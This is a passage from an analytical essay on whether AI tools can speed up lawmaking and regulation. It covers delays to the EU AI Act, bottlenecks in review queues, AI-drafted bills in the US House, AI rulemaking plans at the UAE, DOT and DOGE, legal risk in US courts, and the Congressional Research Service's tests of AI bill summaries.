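| August 2026 to December 2027, the postponement | 16 | Missing technical standards and late national authorities |

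The last high-risk rules, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The reasons in the table are simplified, because legislators also redrafted the Act while they negotiated.

If the standards and national authorities had been ready on time, the 16-month postponement would have been unnecessary and the process would have taken 64 months instead of 80, making it 1.25 times as fast. Also removing the seven months between deal and publication would have made it 1.4 times as fast. The negotiations took 32 months, more of the total than either of these periods.

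Late standards were only one reason for the postponement. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators also cited delays in setting up the national bodies that supervise and assess high-risk systems. A language model might help such a body write its procedures, but somebody still has to fund the body and appoint its staff. In its proposal for the amendment, the European Commission also cited a lack of guidance. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission itself missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, because officials needed more time to take account of feedback.

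Faster writing could have helped most with the standards. The draft standard on quality management reached public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment, on 30 October 2025, a little over 29 months after the Commission's request of May 2023. The enquiry lasted 12 weeks, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. Between those two steps, the Commission has to check whether a standard accurately reflects the Act before it can publish a reference to it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

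This standard took about 41 months from request to legal effect, with about 29 months before the enquiry and eleven and a half from its start. If producing the draft had taken no time, the whole process would have been about three and a half times as fast, enough for a 70% cut. But this is an upper limit, because the experts spent some of those 29 months deciding what the standard should require.

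The cybersecurity standard is further behind. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, shows that the draft went to enquiry in May 2026, eight months late, and lists publication for January 2027. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, so faster work would have brought earlier protection. The adopted law has a fixed timeline instead, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes, so an early standard would only give companies more time to prepare.

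### Work piles up before the next step

Amdahl's law doesn't account for the time rules spend waiting behind one another in a real office, where a faster step can lengthen the wait at the next one. Suppose an agency's drafters finish ten rules a year and its reviewers can handle 12. New tools then let the drafters finish 20, but the reviewers still handle 12, so the backlog grows by eight rules a year. After two years, 16 drafts are waiting, and a new one will wait 16 months for review. If the tools saved six months of drafting and there was no wait before, the new rule takes ten months longer than it would have without them.

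Waits grow even when the reviewers can keep up on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, there is one reviewer, and drafts arrive at random and need varying amounts of work. The average time from a draft's arrival to a decision is then

1/(μ − λ) years,

where μ is the number of drafts the reviewer can handle in a year and λ is the number that arrive. If μ is 12, eight arrivals a year mean an average of three months. With ten arrivals it is six months, and with 11 it is a year.

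A legal deadline might only move the delay to an earlier step. OIRA's 90-day review limit starts when an agency formally submits a draft, so an overloaded office could informally ask agencies to wait before submitting. Similarly, if the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives worked faster, its members would not have any more hours for debate.

Scientific research offers recent evidence that bottlenecks move in this way. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages,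 such as physical experiments and data collection.

According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the scientists who reported a net time saving from AI estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, which can produce more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. Of them, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved verifying AI outputs. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says he does not expect the need for this checking to disappear as models improve, because expert judgement and replication are central to the scientific method.

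The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Hall points out that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. A longer backlog would be less of a problem if the hypotheses in it were good, but the researchers did not measure their quality. A quarter of respondents also saw their backlog shrink. Use of AI is uneven across scientific work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

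Governments would also use language models mostly for reading and writing, and a draft waiting for review resembles a hypothesis waiting for an experiment. But a scientist can add hypotheses freely, whereas an agency may have a fixed list of rules that Congress has told it to write. If its drafters finish the same ten rules sooner and then stop, reviewers will have no more work per year than before. It would be even better if the drafters used the time they saved to help with reviewing. Where the same lawyers write proposals and answer comments, they can spend the hours saved on one task on the other, and the total time could fall by more than Amdahl's law predicts for faster drafting alone.

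### Changing the steps

The best objection to applying Amdahl's law here is that p is not fixed. People can change the statutes, orders and habits that set the steps of lawmaking, and governments already remove steps when they are in a hurry. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) notes that American agencies may sometimes skip the proposal stage. One of the 16 rules in GAO's earlier sample was a "direct final rule" on ozone-depleting substances. The Food and Drug Administration published it as a proposal and a final rule on the same day, and the whole process took 11 months.

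Europe's standards bodies did something similar. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that if the enquiry on an AI Act standard went well, they would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. The drawback is that they can't address comments from the enquiry until the standard's next version, so the first version may keep faults that members have already pointed out.

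Steps can also run in parallel. The Commission requested the AI Act standards 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the experts could start while legislators were still negotiating. But this meant working towards a law whose text was still changing, and the Commission had to amend its request in 2025. AI tools could make parallel work more attractive by reducing the effort needed to redo a draft when the law changes.

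The law that postponed the high-risk rules shows even better how much the pace can vary. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, as the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records. Negotiators agreed on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

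The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with 39 for the AI Act, under the same ordinary legislative procedure. It was a much smaller law, and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to settle. Besides the delay, legislators used it to ban AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images, after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. So institutions can go almost five times faster without changing their formal steps if the task is narrow and the parties want a deal, and emergency laws can go faster still.

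Governments can also add steps. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* proposed to bring back advance notices and formal hearings for the department's costliest rules, which would tend to offset any time saved by its separate plan to draft rules with AI. The department expected minimal delay, but Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. Agencies may choose advance notices for rules that would be slow anyway, so the notice probably explains only part of the difference.

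Congress could shorten the 30-day and 60-day waits before rules take effect, because it created them. It could also set legal time limits for public comment and White House review, although the president can already change the current periods by amending the executive order that sets them. The European Parliament and the Council could bring the AI Act's application dates forward through the same process they used to delay them.

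For an American rule, the gain would be modest. Two 90-day reviews, 60 days of comment and a 60-day wait total about ten months. If the 48-month rule above takes 50 months with the final wait included, halving all these periods would save five months and make the process 1.11 times faster. Most of the remaining time falls in stages with no general legal limit. Congress can set deadlines for those too, and GAO found that rules with a statutory or court deadline may move more quickly. But a legislature cannot dictate how long a manufacturer needs to redesign and retest a product, so an earlier compliance date might sometimes just mean that more companies miss it.

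## Drafting laws and regulations with AI

How much time AI saves in drafting depends on how long lawyers need to check and correct what it writes. Getting a first draft has been easy for some time. In 2023, the California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution about AI, which he called the first federal legislation written by AI (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). The same year, a Brazilian municipality passed the first known AI-written law, and the legislators who voted for it didn't know that ChatGPT had written the text (Sanders and Schneier, *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, 2025).

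The United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation have since announced much bigger plans, and both expect AI to save them a lot of time. Staff in the US House of Representatives started using chatbots without any such plan, and the House's lawyers have had to deal with the drafts.

### The 70% forecast in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2025, the UAE announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that the government created a cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to oversee the work. The office is to build a database of laws and combine it with court judgments and data from government services, so officials can track how laws affect society. AI would then suggest amendments. Officials projected that the system could make the legislative process up to 70% faster.

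That figure could mean a 70% cut in time, as assumed earlier for the 48-month rule, or a process that runs at 1.7 times its old speed, which would cut the time by only about 41%. "Up to" makes either number a best case, and the announcement, as Akin summarises it, doesn't define where the cycle starts and ends.

The government presented a fuller account in a white paper at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* describes the white paper's central idea, a "regulatory digital twin" that would hold all the country's legislation, regulation and case law in machine-readable form. Officials could use it to check how a proposed law would interact with existing ones and to look for gaps, conflicts and redundant provisions. It would also draft legislation within limits that people set, and monitor each new law's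 effects so that officials could issue guidance or make small adjustments.

One of the white paper's principles puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". This priority is sensible, but it differs from the promise made nine months earlier, because a country could make its laws much more coherent without passing any of them sooner. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects the rules to change more often, which is different from both greater coherence and faster passage. Frequent small amendments would help governance keep up with a technology if the original law was roughly right, but companies would have to keep adjusting to them.

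The 70% forecast came out together with the decision to create the office, so it can't have been based on the office's results. Neither Akin nor Pinsent Masons reports how long any law took before or after the system was introduced, and nobody seems to have published a measured time saving since. Even a real saving might not carry over to countries where an elected parliament can reject the government's bills, because the UAE's Federal National Council only advises on federal legislation.

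### AI-drafted bills in the US House

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were asking Claude or ChatGPT for bill text, which the office's lawyers then had to make usable (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). He based his report on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. Someone who had advised the office on the technology told Politico that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to draft the same bill from scratch.

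If that is right, AI makes this step slower. But the claim comes from one anonymous adviser, who didn't say how many hours or bills were involved. The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating Politico's interviews, so they don't add independent evidence.

Congressional aides view AI more favourably. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that chatbots help them work faster, although the tools occasionally cite bills that don't exist. One Republican aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Both accounts could be accurate, because an aide may save an afternoon on a draft that adds a day to a lawyer's work. If lawyers are the bottleneck, as the office's figures suggest, the lawyer's lost day matters more to how soon the bill is ready.

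The head of the office gave those figures to a House subcommittee in April 2025. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), while members introduced only 10,564, so at least 65% of the drafts were never introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments. It had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each would have handled about 380 bills and amendments a year, or roughly one and a half every working day. If one in ten of these needed an extra hour because a chatbot had written it badly, each attorney would lose about a week a year.

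The office has hired quickly, and its attorneys' average experience has fallen. It had 47 attorneys in 2018, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, and 73 in April 2025, with an average of 12.1. By March 2026 it had 78, according to testimony by Burke that Stan cites, and 58% of them had served for less than ten years. Burke says one of the main obstacles is a "training bottleneck", because the experts in an area of law have to teach newcomers as well as do the most difficult drafting. Finding a subtle mistake in a plausible draft probably requires the same experts.

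AI did not create this workload. Nearly four-fifths of the rise from 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress to 10,564 had occurred by the 117th, when members introduced 9,709. That Congress ended about a month after ChatGPT's release. The more recent increase is easy to exaggerate. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* says that requests for legislation were up 72% in 2025 compared with two years earlier, but Burke's figure covers only the first 60 days of each Congress. In that period, requests rose from 3,271 to 5,623, while introduced bills rose by 39%. Easier drafting with AI might help explain why requests grew faster than introductions, but Burke did not attribute the increase to AI.

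Before the Politico report, the office had responded in part by setting up a "formatting only" track for clients who already have legislative text and don't want a legal review. This leaves the lawyers more time for other clients, but it could also let more AI text through, because a member could introduce a bill written by a chatbot without any of the House's drafting lawyers having checked its substance. Such a bill would still have to get through committee and both chambers, and most bills don't. NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals* notes that Politico found no confirmed case of the House or Senate voting on legislation written entirely by AI.

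### Why the repairs take so long

Some of the mistakes concern what a bill is meant to do. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would miss whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose a member wants to give families $1,000 towards childcare. A credit takes $1,000 off the tax a family owes. A deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves $220 for a family taxed at 22% on that income and nothing for a family that owes no tax. An exclusion keeps the money from counting as income, as it can when an employer pays for childcare. A grant can reach families who owe no tax, but somebody has to run the programme and Congress has to fund it.

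A chatbot asked for a childcare bill can choose any of these and produce text that looks finished. The lawyer who receives it can't tell whether the member or the chatbot chose a deduction, and has to ask the staff, who may not know. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026), staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply.

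TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) contrasts this with the methods of Ward Hussey, the main drafter of House tax bills for much of the postwar period. Members first discussed a proposal as a concept. Hussey then questioned their staff about the policy choices, consequences and alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statutory language. The tax-writing committee moved away from this approach in the mid-1990s, when it began requiring legislative text before considering a proposal. The committee was therefore already receiving text before some of the policy decisions had been made, and chatbots have made that much easier.

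This could explain why repairing a chatbot's draft takes longer than writing a new one. The lawyer has to ask what the member wants in either case, but with a chatbot's draft the lawyer also has to work out which parts of the text reflect a real decision and remove the rest.

Other errors are more mechanical. Some AI drafts define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Others cite the wrong section of a statute, or one that doesn't exist. Federal bills often consist of instructions to change existing law, such as replacing one phrase with another in a particular subsection. If a bill cites the wrong subsection, it changes the wrong provision or changes nothing.

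Software can catch many of these mechanical errors. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a proposal would alter current law. Engadget reports that it returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs, whereas a general chatbot may guess. But it would not catch a draft that cites the law correctly and creates a tax deduction when the member wanted a tax credit.

A small mistake in a statute can last for years because correcting it takes another act of Congress. The best-known example is in the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, which provided tax credits for people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Opponents argued that this phrase excluded people in states where the federal government ran the exchange. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2015. Sanders and Schneier say the dispute had put health care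 for more than seven million people at risk.

People wrote those words without help from AI. Sanders and Schneier use the case to argue that AI could be good at proofreading. A model can compare every use of a phrase across a very long bill, and flag the one place where a list of disasters in an insurance law leaves one out. This seems a better use of the lawyers' time than asking AI for whole drafts, because they can dismiss a mistaken warning in about a minute but have to read a whole draft to find out whether it is any good.

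### The Transportation Department's plan

US agencies have a different reason to want AI drafting, since their staff have to write long explanations to accompany regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains.

At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency uses to announce and explain a planned rule. But one employee recalled that it appeared to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter wasn't very worried about errors,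 because staff would proofread the results.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told a meeting that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, within 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department didn't need perfect rules or even very good ones. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone."

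Meeting the 30-day target would save far more time than the 20-minute draft. Going by GAO's sample, about 30 of the 48 months it takes to make a rule pass before the agency publishes its proposal. If the White House has the draft for three of those months, the agency takes 27 months to submit it. Cutting those 27 months to one would shorten the whole process to 22 months, making it about 2.2 times as fast.

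But Gemini's 20 minutes covers only the writing, and the department would still have to fit research, economic analysis and its leaders' decisions into those 30 days. It also has fewer people to do that work. By the time of the report, it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys.

ProPublica's sources said that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that was still unpublished. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists several proposals from the summer of 2026, including ones on emergency medical kits on airliners and medical standards for people with diabetes. It gives their titles and dates, but not how they were drafted. No published rule seems to have been publicly identified as drafted with Gemini, so we can't yet tell whether the department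 has met its target or how good the rules are.

The Department of Transportation (2026) published its final rule on its own rulemaking procedures on 27 April 2026, more than eleven months after proposing it. The 30-day target wouldn't have shortened any of that time, because the 30 days end when a draft goes to the White House.

### Repealing a rule in 2.4 hours

In a leaked 2025 presentation, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led at first, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE assumed that repealing one section of a regulation takes 36 hours of staff time and that its tool would cut this to 2.4 hours, a saving of 93%.

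In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Mike Silver, who wrote rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, finds DOGE's baseline of 36 hours even less believable than the saving. One of his rules bans lenders from tying a loan officer's pay to the interest rate or other terms of a loan. Seven lawyers and economists worked on it nearly full-time for more than a year. At 1,600 hours each, that is about 11,000 hours, or 300 times DOGE's baseline. Silver accepts that a much smaller team could write the repeal, but it would still have to answer difficult questions, because the far stricter underlying statute would apply automatically without the rule.

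Silver distinguishes writing a rule from making one. A model can easily mark what to delete from a regulation, but the agency still has to complete the rest of the rulemaking procedure and explain why it changed its position. DOGE's figure covered the entire procedure but used a baseline suited to the deletion alone, which made it all look quick.

DOGE reported some results. Silver cites The Washington Post's account that its tool had been used for decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. The decisions did not themselves repeal any rules. The promised wave of repeals should have reached the White House for review in the autumn of 2025, but Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that it hadn't appeared, though they don't establish why.

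### What a court can do to a fast rule

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, a judge looks at whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. The insurer State Farm and others brought the leading case against the Transportation Department, which had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in 1983, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

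Under the State Farm decision, an agency can lose in court if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts its evidence. Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, point out that language models are prone to similar mistakes. A model may invent a fact, overlook some of the evidence in a long record, or accept a false assumption in its instructions. An agency that publishes the model's work without catching these mistakes gives its opponents grounds to sue.

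Ascher and Lewis also argue that the agency would have to defend its use of the model. Courts already expect agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods. By analogy, an agency might have to explain how it chose a language model, what it asked the model to do and how it checked the answers. DOGE's proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written repeal, which would be hard to defend as careful consideration. In a separate article, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) calls such arguments reasonable but untested.

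Losing in court can easily delay a rule by more than the time AI saved in drafting it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI drafting saves eight months and that losing in court adds 40 months, because the agency has to fight the case and then largely start again. AI then saves time on average only if it raises the chance of losing by less than 8/40, or 20 percentage points. If checking the draft reduces the saving to one month, the limit falls to 2.5 points. Nobody has measured how much AI drafting changes the risk. Courts sometimes send a rule back for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile, which reduces the delay from a loss.

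Agencies can lose in court over procedure as well as reasoning. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on car sales because the commission had skipped a required advance notice. Silver mentions this case as a warning to agencies in a hurry. A good AI system might help agencies avoid such mistakes, since checking a list of required steps is a routine task it could do reliably.

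The closest court decision so far concerns grants. Techdirt (2026) reports that in May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had unlawfully cancelled millions of dollars in grants for supposedly promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Officials had fed the grants to ChatGPT, asked for very short explanations of why each one was objectionable, and relied on the answers. One official testified that he had not defined DEI. McMahon found the cancellations arbitrary and capricious.

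This shows that a court will reject a decision when officials hand the judgement to a chatbot and can't explain the standard it applied. It is much weaker evidence of how a court would treat a rule that a chatbot drafted and experts then spent weeks revising. The plaintiffs had also questioned the officials under oath and knew how they had used ChatGPT, an advantage that people challenging a rule often lack.

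### When nobody knows that AI wrote the rule

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks the lack of information about agencies' use of AI could protect them from many challenges. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reproduces the abstract of her paper. People can't challenge a rule over an agency's improper use of AI unless they know the agency used it. But agencies don't acknowledge this for specific rules, and readers often can't tell from the text. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume officials have done their jobs properly unless there is good evidence otherwise.

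Her argument applies to only some of the legal risk. If a preamble cites a study that doesn't exist, an opponent can attack the mistake without knowing who or what made it. Secrecy matters more when the text is fluent and free of obvious errors but no official has thought it through. The fault is then in how the agency reached its decision, and the published document may not reveal it.

Ascher's proposed remedy in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* is to ask agencies about their use of AI when commenting on proposed rules. He describes a comment on a proposed civil service rule in which Governing for Impact asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, what instructions it gave, what the AI produced and how staff checked the output. He thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to such comments, although he isn't sure that the law requires them to disclose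 every use of AI.

In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling argues for restricting AI drafting even if agencies disclose it. She argues that officials with a legal duty to give reasons can't outsource writing them. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because setting out the reasons reveals a problem with the conclusion. An official who starts from an AI draft may never have that experience. So she thinks editing the draft isn't enough, since a busy editor will tend to accept how it frames the issue.

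One could object that senior officials already sign rules their staff wrote. Dooling answers that the staff are part of the agency, so the agency as a whole has still done the thinking, whereas outside contractors, lobbyists and AI systems are not part of it. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but a less convincing one of how people think, because a careful lawyer can discover that an argument fails by trying to rewrite it, whoever wrote the first version.

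Ascher takes a more permissive view in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). He compares language models to junior employees, whose work can be useful as long as somebody reviews it properly. Which view is right makes a big difference to how much time an agency can lawfully save. If Dooling is right, AI can help with research and checking, but staff still have to write the preamble, which is much of the text. AI can write the preamble if Ascher is right, and the saving then depends on how long a proper review takes.

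### Longer and more detailed laws

Faster drafting may also change what legislators ask for. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, predict in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI will make American laws longer and more detailed. They think Congress already wants more detail than its staff can easily produce. They cite research showing that significant laws passed between 1993 and 2014 were 65% more complex when one party held the White House and the other controlled at least part of Congress. In that situation, legislators want to leave the president's agencies as little discretion as possible.

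A 2024 Supreme Court decision gave Congress another reason to spell out the results it wants in statutes. The decision ended Chevron deference, under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. AI could supply the detail, since one model can write about subjects as different as farm machinery and street lighting and can work through thousands of pages at once.

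A more detailed statute could speed up governance if it replaces work an agency would otherwise do. If Congress sets a testing requirement itself, for example, the agency may not need to spend four years turning a general instruction into a specific rule, and companies would know sooner what they have to do.

AI changes so quickly, though, that the details in a statute may soon be out of date. An agency can slowly revise its own regulations, but only Congress can amend a statute. Gary Marchant gives the example of obligations that Congress tied to an old ozone standard. A detailed statute can therefore put rules in place sooner but leave governance further behind a few years later, unless Congress also becomes much faster at amending it.

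If AI makes drafting twice as fast but bills become twice as long, drafting takes as long as before and everyone else has twice as much to read. Sanders and Schneier suggest that AI could help with the reading too, by summarising a bill or answering a legislator's questions about how it would affect her district. But they point out that the same tools could also find loopholes or help lobbyists write them. A summary might miss a loophole that somebody had worked hard to hide.

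Sanders and Schneier made these predictions in January 2025 and were mainly concerned with the balance of power between Congress and the president. They don't claim that complex laws will be better, and they give no measurements showing that AI has lengthened bills. They acknowledge that Congress often has political reasons to be vague, because vagueness lets it leave hard decisions to someone else. AI makes detailed laws easier to write without making legislators more willing to take the blame for the details.

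### Whether better models will solve the problem

The mechanical errors that Congress has complained about will probably become much rarer as models improve. House staff were using general chatbots, often apparently without much checking. A newer model that can look up the current US Code and test each amendment against it should rarely cite a section that doesn't exist. Ballou left the office in 2024, so his view that AI will miss the finer points of tax law is weak evidence about models released since.

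Ascher says it is hard to know which faults will last. One that may not, he suggests, is writing objectively wrong legal arguments, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declined to do when instructed to be candid. Silver likewise says his own article might be obsolete within six months. He is most confident about limits unrelated to accuracy, and doubts that AI will replace the discussions in which staff, leaders and outside groups work out what a rule should do, however good its drafts become.

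The same goes for the childcare bill. If the member hasn't chosen between a credit and a deduction, even a more accurate model can't find the answer in the request, and it would be more useful if it asked. TaxProf Blog attributes the flood of bad bills to a workflow in which AI is the only step between an idea and a text. If staff instead used AI repeatedly to test options and find unanswered questions, the blog suggests, Congress might recover some of the expertise it has lost. A chatbot that questioned staff as Hussey did would probably save the lawyers more time than one that drafted flawlessly.

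Better drafts also don't automatically mean less reading. Suppose errors per page fall by 90% while AI triples the number of pages. Total errors fall by 70%, but a lawyer who reads every page has three times as much to read. Lawyers save time only when they trust the drafts enough to check some parts lightly. Doing this too early could be dangerous, because people tend to defer to confident, polished text, and rare mistakes are easy to miss.

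Ascher's rule of thumb is to avoid AI where checking the answer would take about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can readily check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking it against every relevant decision means repeating most of the research. He also wants agencies to review text more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm, and to produce no more AI text than their staff can review. By that standard, the House already has more AI text than its lawyers can comfortably handle.

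The comparison looks better for AI in places with no expert drafters to spare. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, told McQue that members there have no offices or paid staff. She used language models to research how other states protect the data they hold. This led her to a California law, then to a conversation with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then to a bill of her own. Another person reviews her proposals. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills, so an imperfect chatbot could still be an improvement for them.

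Priestley also worries that lobbyists will use AI to write amendments that reach a committee without a lawyer reviewing them. A small legislature would then save time by skipping legal review, the step most likely to catch a mistake.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests testing some of these impressions by having trained people and language models look for errors in the same draft laws, then comparing what each group found. A similar trial could measure drafting time. Some of the House's lawyers would start from an AI draft and others from a one-page description of the same policy, and both groups would record the hours they needed to produce a bill they were willing to send back to the member.

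## Policy analysis, public consultation and advice to decision-makers

Someone has to understand the problem and choose a response before drafting a rule. Speeding up this work could matter more than speeding up drafting, since early research accounted for much of the time spent on some of the US rules that GAO reviewed.

AI tools can now summarise bills, sort public comments, compare proposals and forecast events. Most studies of these tools measured the quality of a single piece of work. A few estimated the hours saved, but none tested whether a decision came sooner than it would have without AI.

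### Bill summaries for Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives members of Congress confidential, nonpartisan research. It also writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov and has a large backlog of them. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that CRS was developing five AI models to help write the summaries. He hoped to use them "soon" so that staff could spend more time on analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024).

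Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told the Committee on House Administration on 25 June 2026 that CRS had spent two years testing six AI models' summaries of about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, she said (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026)). Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reports 3,000 AI-written summaries. Both figures could be right if the models produced about three summaries per bill, in which case fewer than 90 summaries met the standards.

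This test measured quality against a strict pass mark, so it gives little evidence about time. An analyst might repair one failed summary in two minutes and have to rewrite another from scratch. Neither account of the hearing gives the time analysts spent on corrections, or how many first drafts by people would have passed. The House's drafting lawyers reportedly find that repairing an AI-written bill takes longer than writing one themselves, but a summary is shorter and can be checked against the bill. Still, TaxProf Blog argues that experts who spend time looking for errors in AI text have less time to advise Congress.

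The 3% figure also combines models from two years of rapid change. Suppose each of the six models wrote 500 summaries and the newest one produced all 90 passes. Its pass rate would be 18%, which is still poor but would make it much more likely that a model released next year will be useful.

In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, put much of the blame for missing bill summaries on the accuracy standard at the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Library of Congress, which CRS is part of, had asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026). Wilson warned that if CRS insisted on "100 percent accuracy or nothing", the platform would sit unused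 while thousands of bills still had no summary.

She is right that an absolute standard can keep a useful tool out of use. But a 97% failure rate suggests the tool falls well short of perfect, and members rely on CRS partly because they don't have to check its work. The day before Donfried testified, a congresswoman explained why the summary of one of her amendments included the words "Claude responded".

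CRS has since moved to smaller tasks. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried said that staff had divided the work of summarising a bill into separate steps. One early step is to identify which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first, and she thought AI could be very helpful there. Using AI for this step may speed up lawmaking more than clearing the backlog would, because CRS mostly needs help with bills that never reach the floor. Summarising those sooner would help people who search Congress.gov, but it would not make any law pass earlier.

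In fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, CRS plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The evaluation will last 12 months, according to Legis1. The companies will probably replace the underlying models several times in that period, since Wilson says meaningful updates arrive every few months. CRS could therefore choose the best of the five products in autumn 2027 based on tests of models that have since been replaced. Approval might then add to the delay. Wilson says it is not uncommon for the House to take more than a year to authorise a new tool.

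A better design would use the same test each time. CRS could choose a few hundred bills, have analysts agree on what a good summary of each must contain, and rerun the test whenever a company releases a new model. This would show whether any current model is good enough. Recording how long an analyst needs to correct each summary would also be useful, because a model can save time long before its summaries pass the test without correction.

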